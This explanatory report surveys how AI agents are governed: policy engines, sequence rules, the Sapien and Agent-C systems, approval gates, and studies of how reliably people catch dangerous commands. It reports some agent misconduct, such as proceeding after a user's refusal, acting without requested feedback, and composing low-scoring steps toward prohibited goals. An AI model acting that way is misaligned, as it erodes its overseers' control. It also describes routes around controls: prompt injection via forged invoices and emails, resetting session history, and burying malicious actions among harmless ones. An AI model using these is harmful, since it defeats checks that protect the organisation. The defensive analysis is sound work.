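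Rules also depend on accurate tool descriptions. Agentao's read-only mode relies on a label marking whether a tool can change anything, so a mislabeled tool could alter records in that mode. Yan points out that no central authority checks whether the descriptions of MCP tools cover everything the tools do. The mapper test used ordinary descriptions, so an attacker who wrote a misleading one could presumably get more past the mapper than the 14% it missed in the test.

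Rules on single calls still don't stop the invoice fraud when it takes two steps. If the clerk approves the forged change of bank details without checking, the stranger's account is on file and rule 2 allows the payment. The agent could also pay the same supplier $4,900 three times, because rule 2 applies the $5,000 limit to each payment separately.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* distinguishes conditions on the current call from conditions on the session so far, such as a running total that must stay within a budget. A few of ActGov's policies also depend on earlier steps. One blocks the agent from checking the bank balance after a payment unless the user's task requires it. To apply such conditions, the policy engine needs a record of the agent's earlier steps.

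## How can a rule cover a sequence of actions?

The invoice agent is allowed to change a supplier's bank details and to pay invoices. The invoice fraud combines these two actions, so a rule that stops it has to refer to both. Once the agent has changed a supplier's bank details, the policy engine should deny payments to that supplier until a clerk has confirmed the new account.

This rule needs only a very small record of earlier steps. The engine could mark each supplier as "confirmed" or "unconfirmed". A change of bank details sets the mark to "unconfirmed", and a clerk's confirmation sets it back. The engine denies payments to a supplier while its mark is "unconfirmed", and it doesn't need to store anything else about the task.

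### Older rules about history

Security researchers worked on such rules long before AI agents existed. The 1989 Chinese Wall model deals with conflicts of interest at firms that advise competing companies. An analyst may start with any airline's files, but the system then refuses that analyst the files of every other airline. Two analysts can therefore get different answers to the same request because they have read different files. The flexible separation of duties that Ferraiolo and Kuhn discussed also depends on what a person did earlier.

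In 2000 Fred Schneider worked out which policies this approach can enforce. His security automaton checks each action before it happens, tracks which of several states the system is in, and halts the system at the first action that the current state does not allow. The supplier's mark is an automaton with two states. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, a monitor of this kind can enforce only policies requiring that something bad never happens, a class that includes history-based access control.

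The rule "Never pay an unconfirmed account" belongs to that class, but "Always send a confirmation after paying" does not, because the agent could always send the confirmation later, so the engine never has a particular call to block.

### A policy as a function of the path

Kaptein and colleagues give rules of this kind a general form. They define a policy as a function, π(A, P, s\*, Σ), that returns a number from 0 to 1. The number is the probability that the agent's next action would violate the policy. The function has four inputs:

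- A is the agent's identity, with whatever the organisation has registered about it, such as its purpose and owner.
- P is the path so far.
- s\* is the proposed action and its inputs. It has no result yet, because it has not run.
- Σ (sigma) is a state shared across all the organisation's agents, for facts that no single agent's path contains.

An allowlist is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It returns 0 for a tool on the agent's list and 1 for any other tool. The $5,000 limit on payments also uses the action's inputs, and the rule on bank details needs the path as well.

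Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same four inputs can reproduce any decision. A person's approval or a reviewing model's verdict can still affect later decisions, because it becomes a step in the path and policies can check for that step.

Some paths have thousands of steps, so rereading the whole path before every action would be slow. The engine therefore keeps a short summary and updates it after each step. The summary might hold the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether someone has given approval, and the number of steps so far. For the eight example policies that Kaptein and colleagues describe, the summary leads to the same decisions as the full path. A policy added later might depend on a fact the summary doesn't record, so the organisation has to revise the summary and the policies together.

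When several policies apply, the engine combines their scores into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Suppose the agent wants to email someone outside the company. One example policy divides the sensitivity level of the data the agent has read by the maximum level, so data at level 5 out of 10 scores 0.5. Another gives a score that rises steadily with the length of the task, reaching 0.2 after 20 of a permitted 100 steps. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2), or 0.6. The engine compares this with thresholds chosen by the organisation, then lets the action run, pauses it so that a person can review it or the agent can receive a hint, or blocks it and ends the task.

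The thresholds are supposed to follow from a risk budget, B, set for the whole organisation. Kaptein and colleagues want the organisation to get as much useful work as it can from its agents while keeping the sum of the expected final scores of all current tasks at or below B. With a budget of 0.1, the organisation accepts that, of the tasks running at any moment, an average of 0.1 will complete with a violation. If 200 tasks are running, their expected final scores must average 0.0005 or less.

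Nobody yet has the data to calibrate such a number. The 0.5 in the example came from dividing one sensitivity level by another, and the 0.2 came from counting steps, so neither is an estimate of how often such emails break a rule. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem because it would require many paths that people had labelled as violations or not. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiments.

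### Two assumptions in the arithmetic

The formula for combining scores gives the probability of at least one violation only if violations of the different policies are independent. In the example, the true probability would be 0.5 if violations of the two policies overlapped as much as possible, and 0.7 if they never overlapped. The error can grow with the number of policies. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, but if all ten scores result from the same fact, such as an unfamiliar email address, the true probability could be as low as 0.1. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can add up to a block that no single policy would justify.

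The problem doesn't arise for policies that return only 0 (no objection) or 1 (objection). The combined score is then 1 if any policy returns 1 and 0 otherwise, whether or not the policies are independent. Kaptein and colleagues expect most real policies to be of this type, so an organisation could start with yes-or-no conditions and lose little.

The budget also depends on the assumption that the score at a task's last step reflects everything that went wrong earlier. Suppose the agent emails data at level 8 out of 10 to an outside address, and the engine scores the action at 0.8 but only alerts someone. The agent then writes a note and finishes. The example policy on outgoing data returns 0 for any action that sends nothing outside, so the task can end with a score of 0, and the leak is not counted in the budget. Kaptein and colleagues reason that every score already covers the whole path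 because every policy can read the path, but a policy that can read the record of an earlier breach may still return 0 for the next step.

The definition also counts some harm that never happened. If the engine blocks a payment and ends the task, the blocked payment's score becomes the task's final score and uses up part of the budget. An organisation could fix both problems by recording the highest score among the actions that ran.

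### Information barriers between agents

Some violations do not appear in any one agent's path. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm that must keep its advisory side apart from its trading side. An advisory agent reads confidential data about a pending deal, then passes a task to a trading agent. Both agents stay within their own permissions, but the trading agent's reply may contain information related to the deal, which the advisory agent would then hold alongside the restricted data.

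To catch this, the policy engine keeps a shared ledger. When an agent reads data from one side of the barrier, the engine records a tag against that agent. If the agent then proposes an action that involves the other side, the policy returns 1 and the engine can block it. This is the same rule as the Chinese Wall, and the ledger provides the history it needs.

The ledger has to be up to date when the engine reads it. Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with, sells a policy engine whose shared state can lag slightly behind events. According to the paper, this is good enough in normal conditions, but the engine may miss violations when many agents act at once. It is also unclear how much of a helper agent's path should pass back to the agent that delegated the task. Kaptein and colleagues would pass back at least the highest sensitivity level and any barrier tags.

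### Sequence rules for payments

Other systems use logical conditions on past events instead of probabilities. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a system that records events in a graph and checks each proposed action against rules written in Datalog, a logic-based query language. For coding agents, Databricks supplies ready-made rules that depend on what the agent has read, a running risk score or the session's total cost.

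AWS has put such conditions into a commercial product. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports on its policy language, Dogwood, which adds conditions on earlier events to the Cedar rules that AWS already used. The policy engine records each authorised request and each successful result, and a rule can then refer to them. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives examples for an agent that transfers money:

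| Type of rule | When the engine allows a transfer |
|---|---|
| Looked-up payee | A lookup in the past hour returned the same account |
| One-time approval | An approval came in the past hour, and no transfer has completed since |
| Mutual exclusion | The agent has not requested a certain other action in the past two minutes |
| Running total | Transfers in the past five minutes, including this one, add up to less than 3,000 |

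A running total would stop the invoice agent from paying the same supplier $4,900 three times. The looked-up payee rule stops an agent from paying an account number it made up, but does not stop the invoice fraud. Once the agent has changed Harlow Paper's bank details, a lookup returns the forger's account, and the payment matches it. Mutual exclusion does better, because with a longer time window it could deny any payment that follows a change of bank details.

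These rules need careful wording because agents can make several calls at once. InfoQ describes an agent that requests three $2,000 transfers at the same moment, under a rule that caps the total at $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers would allow all three because none has completed yet, while one that adds up requests would deny the third.

According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can use only the history of the current session, going back at most 24 hours. The software that calls the tools chooses the session's identifier, so it can clear the history by starting a new session. AWS therefore warns that limits on the number of calls won't stop a determined caller. Adding or changing one of these rules also clears the history, because it ends the sessions in progress.

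When a new session starts with an empty history, a rule that forbids payment after a change of bank details stops working, because the session has no record of the change. A rule that permits payment only after a confirmation still blocks the fraud, since no confirmation is on record either. For a consequential step, it is therefore safer to require evidence of a check than to look for evidence of trouble.

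The company could also keep the mark in the supplier's record. Its accounts system would mark an account "unconfirmed" whenever the bank details changed, and only a clerk could change the mark back to "confirmed". The policy engine would permit a payment only if a lookup in the same session had returned that account as confirmed. AWS's rules can test the fields a lookup returns, so this would work even if the bank details had changed a month earlier.

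Sequence rules are also harder for administrators to check. AWS provides tools that analyse ordinary Cedar rules mathematically, but InfoQ reports that these tools cannot handle conditions on earlier events. Administrators can instead run sequence rules in a mode that logs their decisions without enforcing them.

### A policy for each request: Sapien

AWS's examples apply to every task, whereas Sapien, a system from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, writes a new policy for each request. Sapien builds on a design from *Contextual Agent Security* (Bagdasaryan, 2025) that judges an action by its context. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google Cloud now uses this earlier design, which Bagdasaryan developed with Lillian Tsai, in its agent platform.

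The paper on *Sapien*, from October 2026, describes the process.

1. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation, and nothing else. It drafts a policy and then corrects its own draft. An attacker's email cannot influence the policy at this stage, because the model has not seen any email.
2. The policy describes the permitted orders of tool calls. It can require one call after another, offer a choice between calls, let a call repeat, or let the steps of two separate jobs mix in any order.
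3. The policy can store the result of a call under a name and test later calls against it. This matters when the request does not contain the details, as with "refund the person who sent me money last week".
4. If the user refers to instructions stored elsewhere, the policy leaves a gap. For "Do the tasks on my to-do list", it permits only fetching the list. Once the agent has the list, the model writes the rest of the policy from it.
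5. Some conditions need judgement, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. Sapien puts one narrow yes-or-no question to a language model. A wrong "yes" removes that one safeguard, but the limits on tools, order and recipients still apply.
6. Sapien turns the policy into an automaton, which keeps track of how far the agent has got. It denies any call that does not fit and tells the agent which condition failed.

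For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", a policy in Sapien's notation could look like this:

```
list_invoices@inv . pay(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(on_invoice))
```

The dot means "and then". The label "@inv" stores the list of invoices under the name "inv". The condition "on_invoice" is a short piece of code that checks whether the stored list includes an unpaid Acme invoice for the proposed amount.

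Suppose the list contains one such invoice, for $620. On a valid path, the agent lists the invoices, and the automaton moves to its second state. The agent then proposes to pay Acme $620. The supplier and amount match, so the payment goes through and the automaton reaches its final state. It would deny a second payment, because the policy allows only one.

On one invalid path, the agent lists the invoices, finds a planted instruction in one of them and proposes to change Acme's bank details. The policy does not include the tool for changing bank details, so Sapien denies the call. If the agent instead proposes to pay Acme $6,200, the condition on the amount fails. If it tries to pay before listing any invoices, Sapien denies the payment because the first state permits only listing invoices.

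This policy would not help if someone had changed Acme's bank details the week before, because it does not mention the account.

Sometimes a call fits the policy in more than one way. If the user wants the agent to forward Acme's invoice and answer a question from Bob, the first search of the inbox could be part of either task. Sapien tracks both possibilities and drops one when a later call rules it out.

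### How well Sapien works

Sapien's developers tested it with four models on two collections of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking settings, each with 11 to 28 tools. Toolathlon has 108 tasks that take dozens of steps, with more than 600 tools from 32 applications such as GitHub and Notion.

Sapien's developers assumed that an attacker had taken complete control of the agent. They counted an attack as ruled out only if they judged that the policy left no sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This test is much stricter than counting how often attacks on a model succeed, so the results are not comparable with the attack rates for MetaPermit and ActGov. They compared Sapien with allowlists that a model had written for each task.

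| Test | Attacks | Ruled out by allowlists | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 | 22.5–35% | 62.5–85% |

An allowlist stops an attack only if the attack needs a tool that the user's task does not. This is often true in AgentDojo, so allowlists do well there. Toolathlon has no attacks, so Sapien's developers wrote some and aimed them at the tools that each task needed. This choice favours Sapien, but a real attacker would also have good reason to target those tools. The Toolathlon figures are probably the better guide for an invoice agent, which cannot do its job without the payment tool.

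In each collection, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien did not rule out depended on the meaning of some text. Usually the harm was in what the agent wrote in a file or message that the policy allowed it to produce, and a rule about the order of steps cannot be used to check whether the text in an email is true.

Agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as with no policy. On AgentDojo, they completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks, depending on the model. On the full Toolathlon collection, the success rate with Sapien stayed within 4% of the rate without a policy. In the smaller test with four models, agents completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it.

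Most of the losses came from policies that were too strict. The model writes the policy before seeing any data, so it has to guess what the data will look like. In one case, the policy used the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, the agent got past 84% of the denials within one retry. On AgentDojo, 11 of the 20 tasks with a denial failed, usually because Sapien had blocked the one change the user wanted and there was no other way to make it.

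Sapien also slows tasks down. Writing a policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model, which is a long wait for someone who wants to make one payment. On Toolathlon, where the tasks are long, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it.

### Checking a call as the model writes it: Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system in which a developer writes the rules once for a whole application. One rule for a shop requires the agent to identify the customer before retrieving an order, which must belong to that customer. Agent-C can also look up facts in the shop's records that the agent never requested, such as which card the customer originally used.

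Agent-C intervenes while the model is generating a call. With an open-weight model, it checks the type of each input as the model writes it. When the call is complete, Agent-C adds it to the path and uses a solver to check whether any continuation of that path could satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C goes back to the tool's name and has the model write another call. Commercial models don't give outsiders this much control over generation, so with them Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again, much like an ordinary policy engine with automatic retries.

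Agent-C's language can also express duties, such as "after opening a file, close it". An open file does not violate this rule while the session continues, since the agent might still close it. If the model tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C can end the session with an error but cannot make the model close the file, which is the limit Schneider identified.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 165 ordinary customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and on 34 hostile cases in which the user wanted something the rules forbade. On its own, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed all the rules in 93% of the ordinary tasks for the shop and 70% of those for the airline. In the 17 hostile shop cases, it followed them 24% of the time and did the intended harm 29% of the time. With Agent-C, it followed the rules every time and did none of the intended harm. It also completed slightly more of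 the ordinary tasks within the rules, 80% instead of 77% for the shop and 44% instead of 42% for the airline.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better or worse without help. The 100% does not depend on the model, because Agent-C runs only calls that satisfy the written rules. It therefore does not show whether the rules match what the shop intended. For example, the shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the condition that Kamath and colleagues print accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its identifier and does not itself check that the card belongs to the customer.

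Agent-C's rules forbid certain sequences and allow the rest, whereas a Sapien policy lists what is allowed and denies the rest. If whoever writes the rules forgets something, Agent-C lets a harmful sequence through, while Sapien blocks a legitimate one. Agent-C's approach suits an agent with one job, such as paying invoices, because the company can work out the dangerous sequences in advance and have people review the rules. Sapien's policies are a better fit for a general assistant, which receives requests that nobody could have planned for.

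### What rules on sequences miss

An agent can cause the same harm in a way the rule's author did not consider. The rule on bank details covers only changes to existing suppliers. If the invoice agent could also create suppliers, it might add "Harlow Paper Ltd" with the forger's account and pay that instead. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents towards such unexpected workarounds. Sapien avoids this when the request is precise, but a request such as "handle my inbox" produces a policy that permits a great deal.

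An agent might also look for such a route deliberately. If it had long-term memory and could see its own scores, it could learn to choose steps that each score low but together achieve something prohibited. In March 2026 Kaptein and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that agents did not do this, but they called the assumption fragile. They suggested that the engine could simulate where a path is heading before allowing the next step, though they did not know how to do this reliably.

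Harm is hard to catch when the actions that cause it are split across separate records. AWS's sequence rules do not cover requests that pass between AWS accounts or regions, and the framework from Kaptein and colleagues covers only one organisation. An agent's notes raise the same problem because they outlast the session in which it wrote them.

Tools that run code are also a problem, because one script could change the bank details and make the payment, and the path would contain only one step. On Toolathlon, Sapien's developers switched off the tool for running Python and required their policies to restrict which shell commands the agent could use. Their results therefore show little about coding agents that can run any code. Kaptein and colleagues would put such code in a sandbox that reports each of its operations as a separate step, but connecting such a sandbox to a policy engine is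 still an unsolved engineering problem.

An organisation can find many overly tight rules before they do damage. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running each new policy on real paths without enforcing it, to see which actions it would have stopped. For the invoice agent, a month of these records would show how many honest suppliers had changed banks and how many payments the rule would have delayed. It would probably not show whether the rule stops fraud, because most months contain no fraud attempts.

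## When should a person approve a step, and do people catch the wrong ones?

The rule on changed bank details stops the invoice fraud only if the clerk who confirms the new account checks it first. If the clerk clicks "confirm" without phoning Harlow Paper, the policy engine lets the payment through, and the log records it as properly approved. Every approval gate has this weakness, because the harness can't ensure that the person it makes the agent wait for will notice a problem.

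### Which steps should stop

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual order for approval gates: deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules pass low-risk ones, and everything else goes to a person. To write the allow rules, a designer sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. Categories that are too coarse stop safe actions unnecessarily, but overly fine ones take a lot of work to keep up to date.

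Cost, effects outside the company and unusual circumstances are also reasons to stop. For the invoice agent, the result might look like this.

| Proposed step | Can the company undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an email without sending it | Yes | The agent |
| Pay $1,840 to an account that the supplier has used for years | Rarely | The agent, within its $5,000 limit |
| Pay $8,000 to the same account | Rarely | A clerk, because of the amount |
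| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | A clerk, after phoning the supplier |
| Pay into an account for the first time | Rarely | A clerk, because it is unusual |

Reversibility alone is a poor guide to which steps need approval, as the change to the bank details shows. A clerk can restore the old account number in seconds, so a gate that checked only whether that step could be undone would let it pass, even though the payment that follows would go to the new account.

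### A poor request and a good one

A person can judge only what the approval request shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews how deployed systems request approval and finds that most requests show a raw command on a single line. Some show only "Allow this action?" with no context. The effects of even a short, readable command can be unclear. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

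Suppose someone has changed Harlow Paper's bank details because of the forged email, and the agent now wants to pay invoice 4471. A poor request would be:

```
Allow pay(invoice="4471", amount=1840.00, account="7305")?
[Yes]   [Yes, and don't ask again]   [No]
```

A better request for the same payment would be:

```
Pay Harlow Paper $1,840 for invoice 4471?

The new account ends in 7305, and the company has never paid into it. The previous account, ending in 2218, was used for 31 payments. The new details came from an email that arrived today at 10:42, and nobody has phoned Harlow Paper to check them. If they are wrong, the bank may be unable to recover the money.

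[Pay once]   [Hold until someone phones the number on file]   [Refuse]
Expires at 17:00 today. Without an answer, no payment goes out.
```

The harness should take these details from the accounts system and the agent's path. If the agent wrote the request itself, the forged email could mislead it into describing the account as "Harlow Paper's new account", and the clerk would then base the approval on the forger's claim.

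### How far an approval reaches

A person who clicks "Yes, and don't ask again" for one payment permits a whole class of payments. An approval for a consequential step should cover one supplier, one amount and one account, and the agent should have to ask again if any of them changes. The approval should also expire, as it does under AWS's one-time approval rule.

Many people prefer broad approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. Many users had also written rules that allowed any Python command, which in practice allows almost anything.

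What a refusal covers can be just as unclear. One developer who refused several requests from Codex told Salerno and colleagues that the agent then stopped asking and carried on. The developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish "don't take this action" from "don't pursue this approach at all". A clerk who refuses the payment to account 7305 presumably means that the money shouldn't reach that account by any route.

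The designer must also decide what happens when nobody answers. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI's agent could in some cases move ahead without the feedback it had asked for. Codex with the newer GPT-6 Astra is more selective, according to the developer site Tenten. It continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer and may fill routine gaps with assumptions, but it waits for an answer before making consequential choices. The invoice agent could likewise prepare the next invoice while the clerk is at lunch, but it should never treat the lack of a reply as permission to pay.

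### Tiers in deployed products

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (January 2025) describes an agent that asks the user to confirm critical actions and refuses high-risk tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes these safeguards in more detail for Operator's successor, which also lets the user take control.

| Tier | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The agent pauses and asks the user | Completing a purchase or sending an email |
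| Supervised use | The product pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation | Working in a logged-in email or bank account |
| Return of control | The user takes over the browser, then hands it back | Typing a password |
| Refusal | The agent declines even if the user asks | Making transfers from a financial account |

OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation and to refuse, so these two tiers depend on the model's behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. It asked every time before completing a financial transaction. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 92% and 98% for two versions of Operator. Supervised use is closer to enforcement because the product stops the agent automatically.

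These results date from July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. OpenAI's developer guide says that GPT-6 Astra is also more likely to ask the user a question when the answer could change the result, and may therefore stop when the user expected it to continue. Even when the model asks at the right moment, the user still has to give the right answer.

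### One dangerous command per session

To test how well people answer permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews an agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed only six that the testers refused, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

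People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Data from ordinary use fits this picture but is harder to interpret. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests and 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The low rejection rate for individual requests isn't proof of carelessness, because most requests are probably for safe commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. The higher rate for plans suggests that people think about them before answering, but not necessarily that they find dangers, since someone may reject a plan just because they want the work done differently.

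The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing at stake. Someone whose live database is at risk might check more carefully, so 13.6% is not an estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and they may have had less deadline pressure than a developer with a release due. The comparison between people and the classifier is more reliable because both judged the same commands. However, a reviewer who refused every command would score 100%, and Anthropic gives no figures from this study for safe commands wrongly blocked.

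The decline over a session also calls for some caution, because Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. Testers who saw the command late may have differed in other ways from those who saw it early.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with classifier approval. Users chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic has since made the classifier the default for most individual and team accounts, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is compatible with the study if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows the system well.

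### When people write the rules in advance

Shell commands are hard to read, and a coding session can produce hundreds of approval prompts. Yan tested easier conditions, with everyday actions described in plain language. Yan preregistered the study, recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

The 113 participants had no software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

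One group approved or refused every action. A model chose beforehand which actions to ask another group about, including all seven overreach actions. The last group began by setting a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of Yan's four categories of action, such as spending money.

| | Approved every action | Model chose what to ask | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
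| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). The gap of about 15 points between standing rules and the model's selection was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

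The standing rules had little effect because most of them only required the agent to ask first. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". When the agent asked, people usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under standing rules, participants had approved 133 at the time, and 15 ran automatically.

The approval rate is high partly because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, which left more permissive people to answer. This can't explain everything, because 19 of the 35 people with standing rules (54%) let the agent read private messages, 17 when it asked and two in advance. Among people who decided on each action separately, 35% did. Yan's design cannot show why the rates differ.

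Before the simulated day began, participants also said how they would want an agent to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule later prompted a participant about an overreach action they had said the agent should never take, and participants approved 24 of these prompts. Participants still reported feeling in control, and no group felt reliably more in control than another.

Overreach can be harmless. Between 84% and 100% of those asked let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and many real travellers would welcome it. The participants also risked no money of their own. Yan added people to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, but the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was larger in the original randomised sample, at 25 points.

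In Yan's study, people who approved every action blocked 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but Yan's participants had several advantages. They answered only 18 prompts, could understand each one, and had reason to object to more than a third of them. Bad requests can be much rarer in ordinary work, where an accounts clerk might see one fraudulent request in a year.

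### How developers say they decide

Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

The interviews help explain why. One developer found that careful reading defeated the purpose of using an agent because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and the developer said, "I stopped caring". A third described having three hours to deliver something and not reading anything.

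In the survey, 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same about unexpected requests. This is sensible, but it works only if people can tell from the request that it is dangerous. Someone can read a command carefully and still not understand what it will do. These answers are also self-reports, and people tend to overestimate their own diligence.

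### A reviewer with limited capacity

If attention runs out, sending more requests to a person can make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts this into a simple model. The reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first C requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20%:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

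Here ℓ is a request's position in the day's queue, C is the reviewer's capacity, and r is the chance that the reviewer catches the action if it is dangerous.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent proposes 100 actions in a day, 10 of them dangerous, and the clerk has the capacity to review 25. A filter sends the clerk the actions that look riskiest, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly among them. The rest run without review.

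| Actions sent to the clerk | Dangerous actions among them | Missed by the clerk | Never reviewed | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |

When the clerk receives all 100 actions, every tenth one is dangerous. The clerk is certain to catch the first two dangerous actions, has an even chance of catching the one at position 50, and has a one-in-five chance of catching each one from position 70 onwards. Sending 40 actions is safer, even though the clerk never sees two of the dangerous ones.

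This result depends on the filter. If it picked 40 actions at random, it would send the clerk only about four of the ten dangerous ones. The clerk would catch about 3.6 of those, and the other 6.4 dangerous actions would run, which is worse than reviewing everything. Cutting the number of requests improves safety only if the company can tell fairly well which actions are dangerous.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions, chosen to include many difficult cases. With a capacity of 25, the safest setting sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones still got through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Turan acknowledges that the formula assumes the decline, so the simulation can't show that real reviewers behave this way. Three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk also agreed only moderately on what to send,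 and one labelled 87 actions safe while another labelled 45 safe.

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. In another of Turan's simulations, a gate that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. With a gate that sent 26%, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

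Anthropic's study supports the decline in the catch rate, but not its starting point. Turan's reviewer starts at 100% and never falls below 20%, whereas Anthropic's testers started at about 17%. If their results are close to typical, fatigue is a smaller problem than the low initial catch rate. A company that only reduced the number of prompts might raise its catch rate from 5% to 17%, but its reviewers would still miss most dangerous commands.

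### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies build and deploy agents, rather than any fault of the reviewers, makes good oversight hard to sustain. An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, and the user has to judge them while doing other work. As the agent does more, the user practises the task less and follows its current state less closely, and so is least prepared in the rare case that needs intervention. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

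Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train on it. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training could teach the agent to write more of them without anyone intending it, making careful review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent. Much of their evidence about declining skills comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation.

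Mitchell and colleagues reject the argument that people will learn to oversee agents as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine leaves the action to the user, while an agent asks for authorisation in the middle of a plan that is already running. They also reject the argument that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, replying that training on people's approvals can't correct a fault in the approvals themselves.

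The usage data partly supports their argument. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, which suggests that many users have chosen not to approve each step. But users still reject 39% of plans, so they have not stopped paying attention altogether. They seem to engage when the question is worth their time, which suggests that better-designed approval gates could recover some of the lost oversight.

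### What might improve approval

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes among controls that a company has documented, controls that someone has observed in action, and controls that change outcomes. It calls for experiments that vary when an approval request appears and what it shows, then measure how many errors people catch. Without such experiments, the evidence for most remedies is indirect.

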